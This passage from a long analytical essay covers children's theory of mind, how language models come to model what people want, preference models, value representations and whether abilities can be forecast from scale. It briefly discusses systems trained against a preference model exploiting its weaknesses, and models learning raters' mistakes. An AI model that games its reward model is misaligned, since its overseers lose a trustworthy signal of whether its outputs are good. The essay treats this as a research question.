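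Nativists, who think that children inherit much of their theory of mind, rely mainly on evidence from infants too young to have learned it from conversation. Hirshkowitz and Rutherford (2021), in *Longer looking to agent with false belief*, used eye tracking and found that seven-month-olds, but not six-month-olds, looked in a way consistent with distinguishing a character with a false belief from one with a true belief. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, reports that toddlers judge a character by its intentions even when its false belief about where a toy is leads to an outcome it didn't intend. Strickland and Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, reject the analogy between mindreading and literacy, which they say rests on three claims, including one about how to treat this infant evidence.

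Heyes can explain the infant findings in two ways. Infants may have a separate system that represents mental states quickly and crudely, or they may be responding to simpler features of what they see, such as colour, shape and movement. In support, she cites evidence that a demanding second task disrupts adults' deliberate reasoning about minds but not their fast, automatic reasoning. If a single mechanism produced both, we would expect the second task to disrupt both.

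A more basic problem for nativists is that the infant findings are unreliable, and the failed replications with toddlers' eye movements are only part of the evidence. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review a decade of large collaborations between infant laboratories and report that several produced null results, or even the opposite of what the researchers predicted. One collaboration of 37 laboratories used a method that had previously shown infants preferring characters who help to characters who hinder, but it did not confirm the preference. This is a problem for studies like Woo's that depend on infants' judgements of others. McMillan and colleagues add that testing more babies cannot establish whether a long look means surprise, interest, confusion or preference.

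Infants may still have the ability, since a bad test can hide it. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether their toddlers lacked the competence or failed to show it. They also report that in pilot studies toddlers did use a character's goal to anticipate what it would do. This fits the older finding that 18-month-olds hand over the food someone else likes. It also suggests a compromise in which children understand goals and desires early, with little help from language, but need a good deal of conversation before they can reason explicitly about false beliefs. Heyes similarly accepts that learning a language may require a basic understanding of what others are trying to do and some record of what they have seen, although she would describe that understanding as knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes.

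### What each view predicts for a network trained on text

If Heyes is right, text should be a very good source of theory of mind, because people use language to teach one another about minds, and novels, court reports and advice columns preserve that teaching. A language model does not need an inborn interest in faces to find people to learn from, because its developers supply their words as training data. It does need a powerful general-purpose way of learning, and Heyes explicitly agrees with advocates of deep learning about how much such mechanisms can do. Dominey (2019), in a commentary on her work, likewise argues that mindreading can develop from a general-purpose mechanism through language. On this view, a model's theory of mind should depend on how much of its training text discusses mental states, and a model trained on text without such discussion should do badly on tests of theory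 of mind, as the early Nicaraguan signers did.

On the nativist view, people write for readers who already have a theory of mind, so they leave out what those readers can fill in. A novelist who writes that Anna saw the letter and turned pale doesn't explain that people can be frightened by what they read. A network without the inherited part of a theory of mind would have to reconstruct that part from what writers do say. It should therefore need much more data than a child, and do worst where writers leave the most unsaid.

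But nativism is a theory about how children acquire the ability, so it doesn't predict that the network will fail. A different learner with different data might acquire the ability in another way. For the same reason, a language model that passes every test would not show that Heyes is right about children.

Sotala's first premise is that evolution produced the ability to model what others want. The less this ability depends on genes, the weaker the premise is as a claim about biological evolution, but the more likely a language model is to acquire the ability. If nativists are right, the premise is true of biological evolution, but some of what evolution produced is in our genes, where a language model can't access it. If Heyes is right, genetic evolution produced only a starter kit, and culture produced most of the rest. The premise is then largely false as a claim about genes, but a language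 model has an excellent chance of acquiring the ability, because culture passes it on in words.

### Moravec's paradox

An observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec seems to contradict Sotala. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec noted that it was comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give one the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has refined these skills so much that we use them without effort and don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we find it hard because we are not very good at it.

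Moravec infers that an ability is hard to build from how long evolution has been improving it. On this view, the fact that an ability evolved long ago and is now effortless isn't evidence that it is easy to build, and may instead reflect how much improvement it took. Sotala infers that an ability is easy to build from the fact that it evolved at all.

Social ability fits Moravec's pattern only in part, because some social skills are old in evolutionary terms and others are new. Many species share our ability to follow another animal's gaze, and people who carry a table together coordinate without conscious thought. Working out that Tom falsely believes the shop has run out of pens is slower, and children learn to do it years after they can follow a gaze. Moravec's paradox therefore predicts that reasoning about Tom's belief will be easier for machines than helping someone carry a table.

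Another explanation for the same pattern is that people write a great deal about mistaken beliefs and almost nothing about how they pick up tables. Moravec was writing when programmers mostly had to spell out the rules a machine would follow, and nobody can spell out rules for a skill they use unconsciously. A network that learns from examples can do without those rules if it has the examples. Moravec's reasoning implies that language should be hard for machines because adults use it effortlessly, yet networks learned it from an enormous written record. How hard an ability is for a network seems to depend more on the available data than on how long ago the ability evolved.

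### Networks that never read human text

A network trained on human writing may have learned about minds from people who already understood them, so systems trained without such writing are a cleaner test of whether social abilities are easy to develop.

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network to predict the actions of simulated agents moving around a small grid. The agents sought different objects, and some could see only nearby squares. In a version of the Sally–Anne test, objects sometimes changed places while an agent was elsewhere. The network learned to predict that an agent who could not have seen the change would still head for the old location. It could also make predictions about new agents after observing a little of their behaviour, but these agents were of the same kinds as those in its training, and they did little except fetch objects.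 The experiment shows that a network can learn to allow for false beliefs from behaviour alone, without reading about them, in an environment designed so that this improves its predictions.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, tested how far such an ability would extend by itself. They trained language models from scratch on roughly a million computer-generated stories in which characters leave a room one after another, sometimes moving an object to a new container as they go. During training, the models answered only first-order questions, such as where Oliver thinks the object is. The test then included second-order questions, such as where Oliver thinks Jack thinks it is, and third-order questions, which add another person.

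The models answered almost all the first-order questions correctly. Their accuracy ranged from 78.7% in the simplest stories to 55.8% in the most complicated on second-order questions, and from 69.3% to 45.7% on third-order questions. A random guess among the three containers would be right a third of the time. Wang and Wang conclude that the models generalised spontaneously from first-order to higher-order theory of mind, without any advanced skills such as general reasoning.

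Chance is too low a bar for this conclusion. In these stories, Oliver knows what Jack believes only if he was still in the room when Jack left. Otherwise, the correct answer is simply Oliver's own belief, because he assumes that Jack shares it. The simplest stories have four characters, which makes 12 possible ordered pairs, and in only four of these does the first person know what the second believes. Now imagine a model that ignores Jack and answers every question with Oliver's belief, as its training taught it to do. It will be right for eight of the 12 pairs, and in a third of the remaining cases the two beliefs will happen to coincide:

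8/12 + (1/3 × 4/12) ≈ 78%

The trained model scored 78.7%. In the most complicated stories, the same calculation gives 80%, far above the model's 55.8%. A model could get these results without any grasp of nested beliefs. The largest model Wang and Wang trained, with 1.1 billion parameters, did better, scoring above 80% on both second-order and third-order questions. A model that ignored the second person would score between 70% and 84% on the second-order questions, depending on the setting. The largest model may therefore have learned something about nested beliefs, but the margin is small.

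Even the first-order result has a simple explanation. Characters in these stories never return after they leave, so their beliefs are fixed when they leave. To answer correctly, a model only has to find the sentence in which Oliver leaves and look up where the object was at that point. Wang and Wang found that models with 80 million parameters generalised about as well as their main model, which had 370 million. This is expected if the task needs little more than a lookup, and it is weak evidence about the scale that theory of mind would need in more complicated situations.

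Multi-agent reinforcement learning is closer to the conditions under which animals evolved. Several networks act in a shared environment and learn by trial and error from rewards. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll and colleagues used a simplified video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Networks that had trained with copies of themselves worked well together but much less well with people, because they had learned the habits of one kind of partner. Networks did better with people when they had trained with a model of how people play.

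Strouse and colleagues reduced this problem without using any human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), they trained a network in the same kind of game with varied partners, including half-trained ones that played badly. The network cooperated better with people than the alternatives they tested, and people preferred it as a partner. Varied partners partly replaced the human examples that Carroll and colleagues had used. However, a good partner in a kitchen game may not need to represent anyone's preferences, and may only have learned to adjust to where the other cook is standing.

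These experiments modestly support Sotala's argument. Networks can acquire simple social abilities without human text, in far less time and with far fewer individuals than evolution required. But the researchers chose environments in which those abilities were useful, and the networks generalised mainly to situations and partners similar to those in training. None of the experiments produced a network that could work out what an unfamiliar person wants in an unfamiliar situation.

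### What the success of language models would be evidence for

A language model's success at social tasks would be only weak evidence for Sotala's argument, which predicts that learned systems will acquire social abilities as they grow. We would expect the same success if such abilities were very hard to develop from nothing but fairly easy to learn from people who already have them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained on text would succeed with 95% probability if social abilities are easy for learners in general, and with 90% probability if they are hard to invent but text teaches them. Starting from even odds, its success would raise the probability of the first explanation only to about 51%.

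Reading shows how much the two explanations can differ. People have invented writing independently only a few times, yet Heyes notes that more than 80% of the world's population can now read. A class of literate seven-year-olds is therefore not evidence that writing is easy to invent. Much the same applies to a language model trained on billions of sentences about what people want and believe. Its ability to model preferences doesn't show that this ability is easy to develop without such text.

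Only a fairly weak version of the evolutionary argument carries over to trained networks. Animals show that physical systems can model other minds to some degree, and the experiments without human text show that training can produce simple versions of the ability. Together, these suggest that networks face no barrier in principle. But human writing explains any success in language models better than the ease with which evolution found social abilities, and the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the ability were easy for learners in general, it should extend to people and situations that nobody has written much about. If it comes from text, it should be strongest on the wants and beliefs that people often describe, and weaker on those they rarely mention. A model would then know a great deal about what brothers tend to like for their birthdays, but much less about what a particular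 brother would like.

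## How does a network trained on text come to model what people want?

Developers pretrain a language model only to predict the next token. But people usually write because they want something, and what they want affects the words they choose. A network that can infer what a writer wants will therefore predict the writer's words better than one that can't.

### A review of a quiet hotel

Suppose half the people who review hotels on a website like quiet hotels and the other half like lively ones. A review that says the hotel was silent after nine o'clock ends with either "lovely" or "dull". Reviewers who like quiet hotels choose "lovely" 90% of the time, and those who like lively ones choose "dull" 90% of the time.

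We can measure a model's error on the last word in the same way as pretraining loss, but with base-2 logarithms, which give the result in bits. A model that knows nothing about the reviewer can do no better than give each word 50%, which costs 1 bit. A model that knew the reviewer's taste would give the likelier word 90%, and its average cost would be:

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

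Knowing the reviewer's taste would therefore save 0.53 bits.

In practice the model has to infer the reviewer's taste from earlier sentences. Suppose every review mentions either the books the reviewer read on holiday or the bars he visited. People who like quiet mention books 80% of the time, and the others do so 20% of the time. After a mention of books, the model should put the probability that the reviewer likes quiet at 80%, and the probability of "lovely" at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. This one clue lowers its average loss by 0.17 bits, to about 0.83, and further clues would bring the reduction closer to 0.53 bits.

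Training favours any change in the network that improves its predictions in this way, even though nobody has labelled the reviewers by taste. With only one clue, the network could associate books directly with "lovely". But if 1,000 different clues reveal a reviewer's taste and 1,000 later words depend on it, the network would need a million such associations. If it first estimates the taste and then uses the estimate to predict the words, it needs only about 2,000, and so uses far fewer of its limited parameters.

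### Models of writers

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models, while predicting text, sometimes form rough, partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. It also argues that these representations influence what the model writes, much as a person's real intentions influence what they write. The paper starts from a philosophical account in which people combine beliefs about how the world is with desires about how it should be, form intentions, and act on them. Writing a sentence is one such action. The training data contain only the sentences, so a model that predicts them well has to infer the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them.

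Andreas tested the claims on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without telling it who wrote each one. He then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal state, to identify the type of author. After five statements, it was 98% accurate. That is close to the best possible accuracy if the two sets were equally large and didn't overlap, because an author who believed both would open one article in 16 with five statements from a single set. When Andreas fixed the network's initial state to the average for the first type of author, it wrote that author's statements 89% of the time.

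The encyclopedia's articles contradict one another, and so do the articles the network writes. Andreas therefore doesn't credit the network with beliefs of its own. The network can imitate any of the authors, given a few sentences that show which one.

He also describes an experiment in which Radford and others trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. They found that a single unit could predict whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. They could also make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by setting this unit to its highest or lowest value. But a review's tone is visible in its words, and a unit that tracks tone may not track what the reviewer wanted. In the hotel example, the model has to represent what each guest wants, because the same silence pleases one and disappoints another.

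### Why a single linear layer can be enough

Post-training puts this knowledge to a new use. In the standard design, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, a preference model's last layer is linear. It takes the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the question and answer at the last token, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

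A single new linear layer can be enough because the layer it replaces is also linear. During pretraining, the network had to arrange its information so that a linear layer could use it to predict the next word. People tend to write "thanks, that's exactly what I needed" after a good answer and "that's not what I asked" after a bad one. To predict which will come next, the network has to make information about the answer's quality available to its last layer. The new layer then only has to learn which of the available features raters reward. In support of this, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that hidden states in a chatbot's later layers correlate with people's preferences, and that answers with more similar hidden states tend to get more similar scores.

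The new layer may also need few comparisons. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) showed in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that the error in the estimated weights is in general proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. If only k of the features matter to people, the best possible error is proportional to (k/n) × log(d/k). When 20 of 2,048 features matter, this is about 22 times smaller than d/n, ignoring constants. Their theory assumes that the network already computes the right features.

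Post-training the chatbot itself also depends on what pretraining has taught it. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose a pretrained model gives a helpful answer 10% of the time and an unhelpful one 90%. If β is 1 and the helpful answer's reward is higher by 3, its odds rise by a factor of about 20, from 1:9 to about 20:9, which raises its probability to 69%. An answer that the original model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

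*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) argues from earlier research that pretrained models already have much of their competence and that post-training adds little. That claim is too strong for mathematics and following instructions, where post-trained models do far better than pretrained ones. It is more plausible for knowledge of what people value, because pretraining data contain so much of it.

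### Are values almost free?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that a system learns values with little training beyond its general learning. Engineers can build a preference model by adding a small layer to a language model, and people discuss their values constantly, so there is plenty of text to learn them from. Millidge expects a system's values to carry over to new situations better than its abilities do, while many people who worry about AI expect the reverse. He thinks it is easier to judge outcomes than to bring them about. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, and in computer science, checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume that it is bad, whereas one that is unsure how to act has to explore.

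The layer's small size is weaker evidence than it looks, because the layer depends on the whole network beneath it. On a network with a billion parameters, a linear layer may have only about 2,000. This shows how little remains to be learned after pretraining, which is partly Millidge's point, but it doesn't show how much the network had to learn first. Engineers also often train more than the layer. Yao and colleagues treat the network as fixed for simplicity, but they note that Ouyang and others trained it too when they used human comparisons to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions.

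When researchers leave the network unchanged, the results can be modest. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of a 2.6-billion-parameter model to identify which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. A linear probe was right 61.5% of the time and a small nonlinear network 64.9%. Always picking the longer reply would have given 51.8%. An earlier version of the paper had claimed 95.2% accuracy, but the preferred reply always came first in that test, and the evaluator had learned to favour the first reply. When Kirin reran the test with the order reversed, the evaluator's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%.

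Other small layers have done about as well. *OR Else* (2026) used one with about a million parameters on a frozen Llama model, which reached only 60–61% even on its own training pairs. On the same collection of human choices that Kirin used, *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 66% for a linear model and 62% for a fully trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so the layer's simplicity isn't always what limits accuracy. People's choices between two replies are also inconsistent, so probably no method could get near 100%. Still, these figures suggest that pretraining supplies useful information about preferences but not a finished preference model.

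Judging is often easier than producing. A diner can tell that a soup is bad without being able to cook a better one. A proof is easy to check because a reader can verify each step, but a judge of medical advice may need to know nearly as much as the person who gave it. Judging is harder still when someone has made the thing to fool the judge, as with a forged banknote.

Even when no answer is designed to fool the judge, picking the one with the highest score tends to select answers the judge has overrated. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers, of which ten are excellent. A judge gives top marks to nine of the excellent answers and to 20 of the other 990. It has misjudged only 21 answers in 1,000, but just nine of the 29 with top marks are excellent.

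*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness. A linear layer on a frozen network for images and text made a strong preference model, but models that predicted preferences more accurately were not necessarily better at picking the best of several outputs. Retraining on checked outputs from the captioning system improved the choice of captions but lowered accuracy on the standard test. Millidge acknowledges that a system trained directly against a preference model could find the model's weaknesses, but this exception covers much of the practical use of preference models because developers commonly train systems this way.

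His advice to assume the worst when in doubt helps only if the judge can detect its own uncertainty. A standard preference model cannot indicate that a score is uncertain, so a mistakenly high score looks the same as a correct one.

The comparison with children is mistaken because having preferences is different from modelling other people's. The 14-month-olds who offered crackers to an adult who preferred broccoli knew what they themselves liked, but they had not yet learned to model someone else's preferences.

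Millidge's point about the amount of text is stronger. People write a great deal about fairness, kindness and what makes a good holiday, and learning what they tend to value helps a network predict their words. But they write much less about how to weigh one value against another in a particular case. For example, most people say they value honesty, but few have written about how honest they want a friend to be about their singing.

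### When values appear inside a network

If networks learn about values from ordinary text, researchers should be able to find traces of this knowledge before post-training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, looked for them in OLMo-2, an open language model with published versions from early in its training. He probed 37 versions of the one-billion-parameter model, saved 1,000 training steps apart. After 1,000 steps, the probes could distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman".

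That could mean only that the network had learned something about the word "betrayed". Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote pairs in which the same action is right or wrong depending on the context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a younger brother or to humiliate him. Probes began to distinguish these at around 5,000 steps, when the network had been trained on roughly 10 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the total for the full training run.

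Individual words could still reveal the answer for some of these pairs, and a classifier that used only words got 63% right. To rule this out, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three kinds of pair and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of those words. The probes still worked, which suggests that the network had combined the words into some general representation of right and wrong.

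*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) measured how the network's directions for six moral concepts related to one another across the same 37 versions. A direction is a pattern of change in the hidden state that goes with a concept. The six directions were almost unrelated at the start, took on their arrangement early, and then changed gradually. Both findings concern one small model and broad moral categories, so they do not show when a network can represent what a particular person wants.

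A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test whether a representation affects behaviour, researchers steer the network by adding a direction to its hidden state and seeing how its answers change. *BACH-V* (2026) reports that steering along directions for particular human values changed models' judgements of concrete events and their decisions, but did not significantly change their judgements of abstract value concepts. This suggests that these directions affect behaviour, at least when a model has to apply a value.

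Preference training can change internal representations too. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction that seems to track how well a model's own attempt at a task is going. Steering a model along this direction made it express more confidence and made it less likely to revise its reasoning. Training models to prefer a particular word also raised that word's position on the axis. This is evidence about how a network comes to favour something itself, rather than about its knowledge of what people favour.

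### Do all networks find the same values?

In 2020, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed that many learning systems may arrive at the same concept of human values. In *Alignment By Default*, he imagines a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but we would not know where to look. Trees would be just as hard to locate in a molecular model of a forest. Yet real networks trained for prediction often represent trees simply, for example with a single unit or direction.

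Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises whatever information about a thing is relevant far away from it. The exact position of a molecule in a tree makes no detectable difference at a distance, but the presence of the tree does. A network that can't track every molecule will predict better if it uses such summaries, so different networks should arrive at similar ones. Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns.

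He put about a 70% chance on a broad class of predictive systems ending up with a simple representation of human values, but only about a 10% chance on AI coming to pursue those values by default. One reason for the difference is that ratings reflect people's values imperfectly. A network trained on ratings might draw on its representation of what people value, or it might learn what raters reward, including their mistakes.

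The main objection is that different networks can learn the same concepts of what people care about without learning the same estimate of how much people care about each thing. Predicting human behaviour requires the concepts of love and freedom. But people differ in how much of one they would give up for the other, so there may be no single summary of human preferences for every network to learn. Wentworth has since moved towards this view. He remains fairly confident that the things humans value are natural abstractions, but is much less sure about the values themselves.

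Studies of networks' internal states give some support to both the proposal and the objection. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) used the psychologist Schwartz's theory of values, which arranges them in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism next to each other and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. For each of 20 values, the researchers collected pairs of answers, one expressing the value and one neutral. In their simplest method, the direction for a value was the average difference between the network's hidden states for the two answers. They then tested whether values close together on the circle had similar directions.

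In a nine-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the two arrangements was 0.46 with this method and 0.51 with a more elaborate one, where 1 would be a perfect match. The reported statistical significance is too high because the calculation treats 190 pairs of values as independent when they come from only 20 directions. The match improved with the number of parameters in both model families tested for this. It weakened after instruction tuning, from 0.51 to 0.33 with the more elaborate method. All these networks learned from human writing, much of it probably the same, so their resemblance to the human circle may come from shared data rather than from a pattern that every learner would discover.

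When Abootorabi and colleagues used these methods to steer a model towards one value, it also tended to choose answers expressing compatible values more often and opposing values less often. Other steering methods changed the target value about as effectively, but their directions were almost unrelated to the circle, and their effects on other values were much less predictable. A change in behaviour alone therefore does not show that researchers have found the network's own representation of a value.

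Networks differ more in which values they rank highest. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how ten leading preference models scored one-word answers to questions such as what is "the greatest thing ever". Models built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, while those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence. In earlier work, a Gemma-based model had ranked "love" first and a Llama-based one had ranked "freedom" first, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

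Christian and colleagues then trained their own preference models on identical data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped closing. Bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then both still differed from a third family, Qwen. In Llama and Gemma chatbots, the gap between "love" and "freedom" generally grew with model size. This result rests on one question, and may partly reflect larger models' greater certainty about their answers. But it fits the objection to Wentworth that larger networks can associate values more as humans do and still differ in which they rank first. A developer who builds a preference model on one of these networks starts with its leaning towards love or freedom, and needs enough comparisons from raters to outweigh it.

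## When can a model's abilities be forecast from its scale?

Developers can forecast a larger model's pretraining loss much more accurately than its individual abilities, such as working out what someone wants. The loss is an average over all the text a model sees, while a test of one ability depends on how well the model predicts a small part of that text, and those predictions may improve at a different time from the rest.

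### Why pretraining loss falls smoothly

The standard formula for pretraining loss adds a floor to two terms that shrink with scale:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since text is never fully predictable. Even a model that knew every hotel guest's taste would sometimes get the last word of a review wrong. Researchers estimate the constants by training many models and fitting the formula to their losses. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) credit Hoffmann and others with popularising this version of the formula. They note that training computation is proportional to N × D, because the network runs on every token.

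Suppose the floor is 1.7, and a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a parameter term and a data term of 0.4 each, for a loss of 2.5. If both exponents are 0.3, a tenfold increase in parameters or data halves the corresponding term. With the same data, a model with 10 billion parameters would have a loss of 2.3, and one with 100 billion would have 2.2. Without more data, no number of parameters would bring the loss below 2.1.

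Averaging the loss over so many tokens hides individual abilities, including important social ones. For example, one token in 100,000 might depend on what somebody falsely believes. If a model goes from guessing among three possibilities to giving the right one a probability of 95%, its loss on those tokens falls by about 1.05, but its average loss falls by only about 0.00001, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

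### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected dozens of examples of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called these abilities emergent in their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

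In one test, models must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given a single worked example. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and 540 billion parameters. So when models of several sizes all score at chance, that is poor evidence that a larger model will also fail.

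Wei and colleagues knew that the scoring might exaggerate how sudden the gains were. On six of the tasks, they found that the models' loss on the correct answers fell even while the scores stayed near chance. They doubted that scoring was the full explanation, partly because sudden gains also occurred on multiple-choice tests. They also could not use the loss to predict when a score would rise.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had produced most of the jumps by their choice of metric. Consider a task whose answer is ten tokens long, scored by exact match, so that one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right with probability p^10:

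| Accuracy on each token | Exact ten-token answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

As the model grows, its per-token accuracy improves steadily, but its exact-match score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation that treats them as independent matched the published curves well. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gives exact answers 0.1% of the time will usually get none right on a test of 200 questions, so it will seem unable to do the task.

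Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden gains became gradual. When they kept exact match but added many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. They also made image networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

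This shows that a score can jump without a jump in the model, but not that anyone could have forecast the score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden on an all-or-nothing test and gradual on a finer one. The answer should depend on whether someone could have used the finer measure beforehand to predict the result on the test that matters. For a bank transfer, that test is exact match, because an account number with nine of its ten digits correct is useless.

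### What a two-way preference test can hide

In a preference test, a model usually has to predict which of two answers a rater preferred, so it needs to make only one correct choice instead of ten in a row. If its chance of choosing correctly rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, its accuracy rises by the same amounts. The effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described therefore distorts preference tests much less than exact-match tests.

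Accuracy can hide gradual improvement in a preference model. The model gets full credit for a pair if it scores the preferred answer higher than the other, by any margin. Suppose the preferred answer's score minus the other's rises from −0.5 to −0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice rises from 38% to 48%, but the model still gets the pair wrong. A further rise to 52% would make the pair count as correct.

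On a test with thousands of pairs of varying difficulty, these small jumps happen at different scales and average out. If most of the pairs are about equally hard, the jumps may happen at similar scales and look like a sudden gain. This is one possible reason why only the larger preference models improved on some of the tests in the WorldPM study. Reporting the probabilities as well as the accuracy would help to test this explanation.

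Accuracy also doesn't show which pairs a model gets right. A score of 60% could mean 60% on every kind of pair, or 90% on pairs where nearly everyone agrees and 30% on an equal number where the rater has unusual tastes. A larger model might improve on the first kind and get worse on the second, leaving the total unchanged. A model choosing a present for Tom needs to do well on the second kind.

### Three explanations of sudden gains

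Some gains still look sudden after researchers have changed the metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues explain these by pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2.

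On the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. This metric is continuous, yet it too began to rise only when the loss had fallen far enough. A second continuous metric, the squared error of the model's probabilities, improved somewhat earlier, but they point out that this error can fall without the model getting any better at the task.

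If an ability depends on loss, it does not appear at a fixed model size. In the invented example above, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens reaches a loss of 2.2. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 52 billion tokens reaches the same loss with about a quarter of the computation.

Developers could use a loss threshold to forecast abilities if they knew it in advance, but they discover it only when a model crosses it. Du and colleagues trained 28 of their smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed near chance on the four hard tests. Someone who had seen only those models would have had no reason to expect improvement. The threshold of 2.2 also does not carry over to other models, because loss depends on the text and on how developers divide it into tokens.

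Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2023, in which a network learns many separate skills, roughly in order of how often they are needed to predict the training text. The network may learn each skill suddenly, but there are so many that the average loss falls smoothly. Suppose the second most common skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. A network that has learned the ten most common skills still lacks the one it needs about 6% of the time. With 100 skills this falls to about 0.6%, and with 1,000 to about 0.06%. Each tenfold increase in skills cuts this percentage by roughly the same factor, as in a scaling law.

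If a network first learns the skills its training text requires most often, it should learn early that people like praise, which comes up constantly, and much later how a proud man reacts to praise he thinks he hasn't earned. A developer could then in principle forecast when a skill will appear by counting how often the text requires it. In practice, nobody knows how to count the sentences that require a particular social inference, such as recognising that someone has given up on buying a pen.

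Neither explanation accounts for chance, although the random seed can affect when a network acquires an ability. To study this effect, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that usually succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share in the successful group rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped when that group became the larger one. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error.

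Most published scaling curves rest on one training run at each size, so readers can't tell from them whether a sudden improvement reflects a threshold or luck. Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, and may then report a threshold between them. The developer also has a 9% chance of seeing the small one succeed and the large one fail.

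Training many large models from scratch would cost too much. For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues instead took a language model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last layers in 80 different ways, and trained each version further on a mixture of news and exam questions. Some versions scored near zero on the exam, and the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The distribution of average losses on the training text across all versions had a single smooth peak and showed no sign of this split.

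This result counts against the idea that a model's average loss determines what it can do. But the low-scoring versions had mostly failed to learn the multiple-choice format, which is much simpler than knowing the answers, and resetting a few layers is a poor substitute for training from scratch. The explanations may also be compatible, since loss could determine how likely a model is to have learned something, while whether a particular model near the threshold has learned it depends on chance. In the same experiment, nearly all the reset models that were three times as large learned the format.

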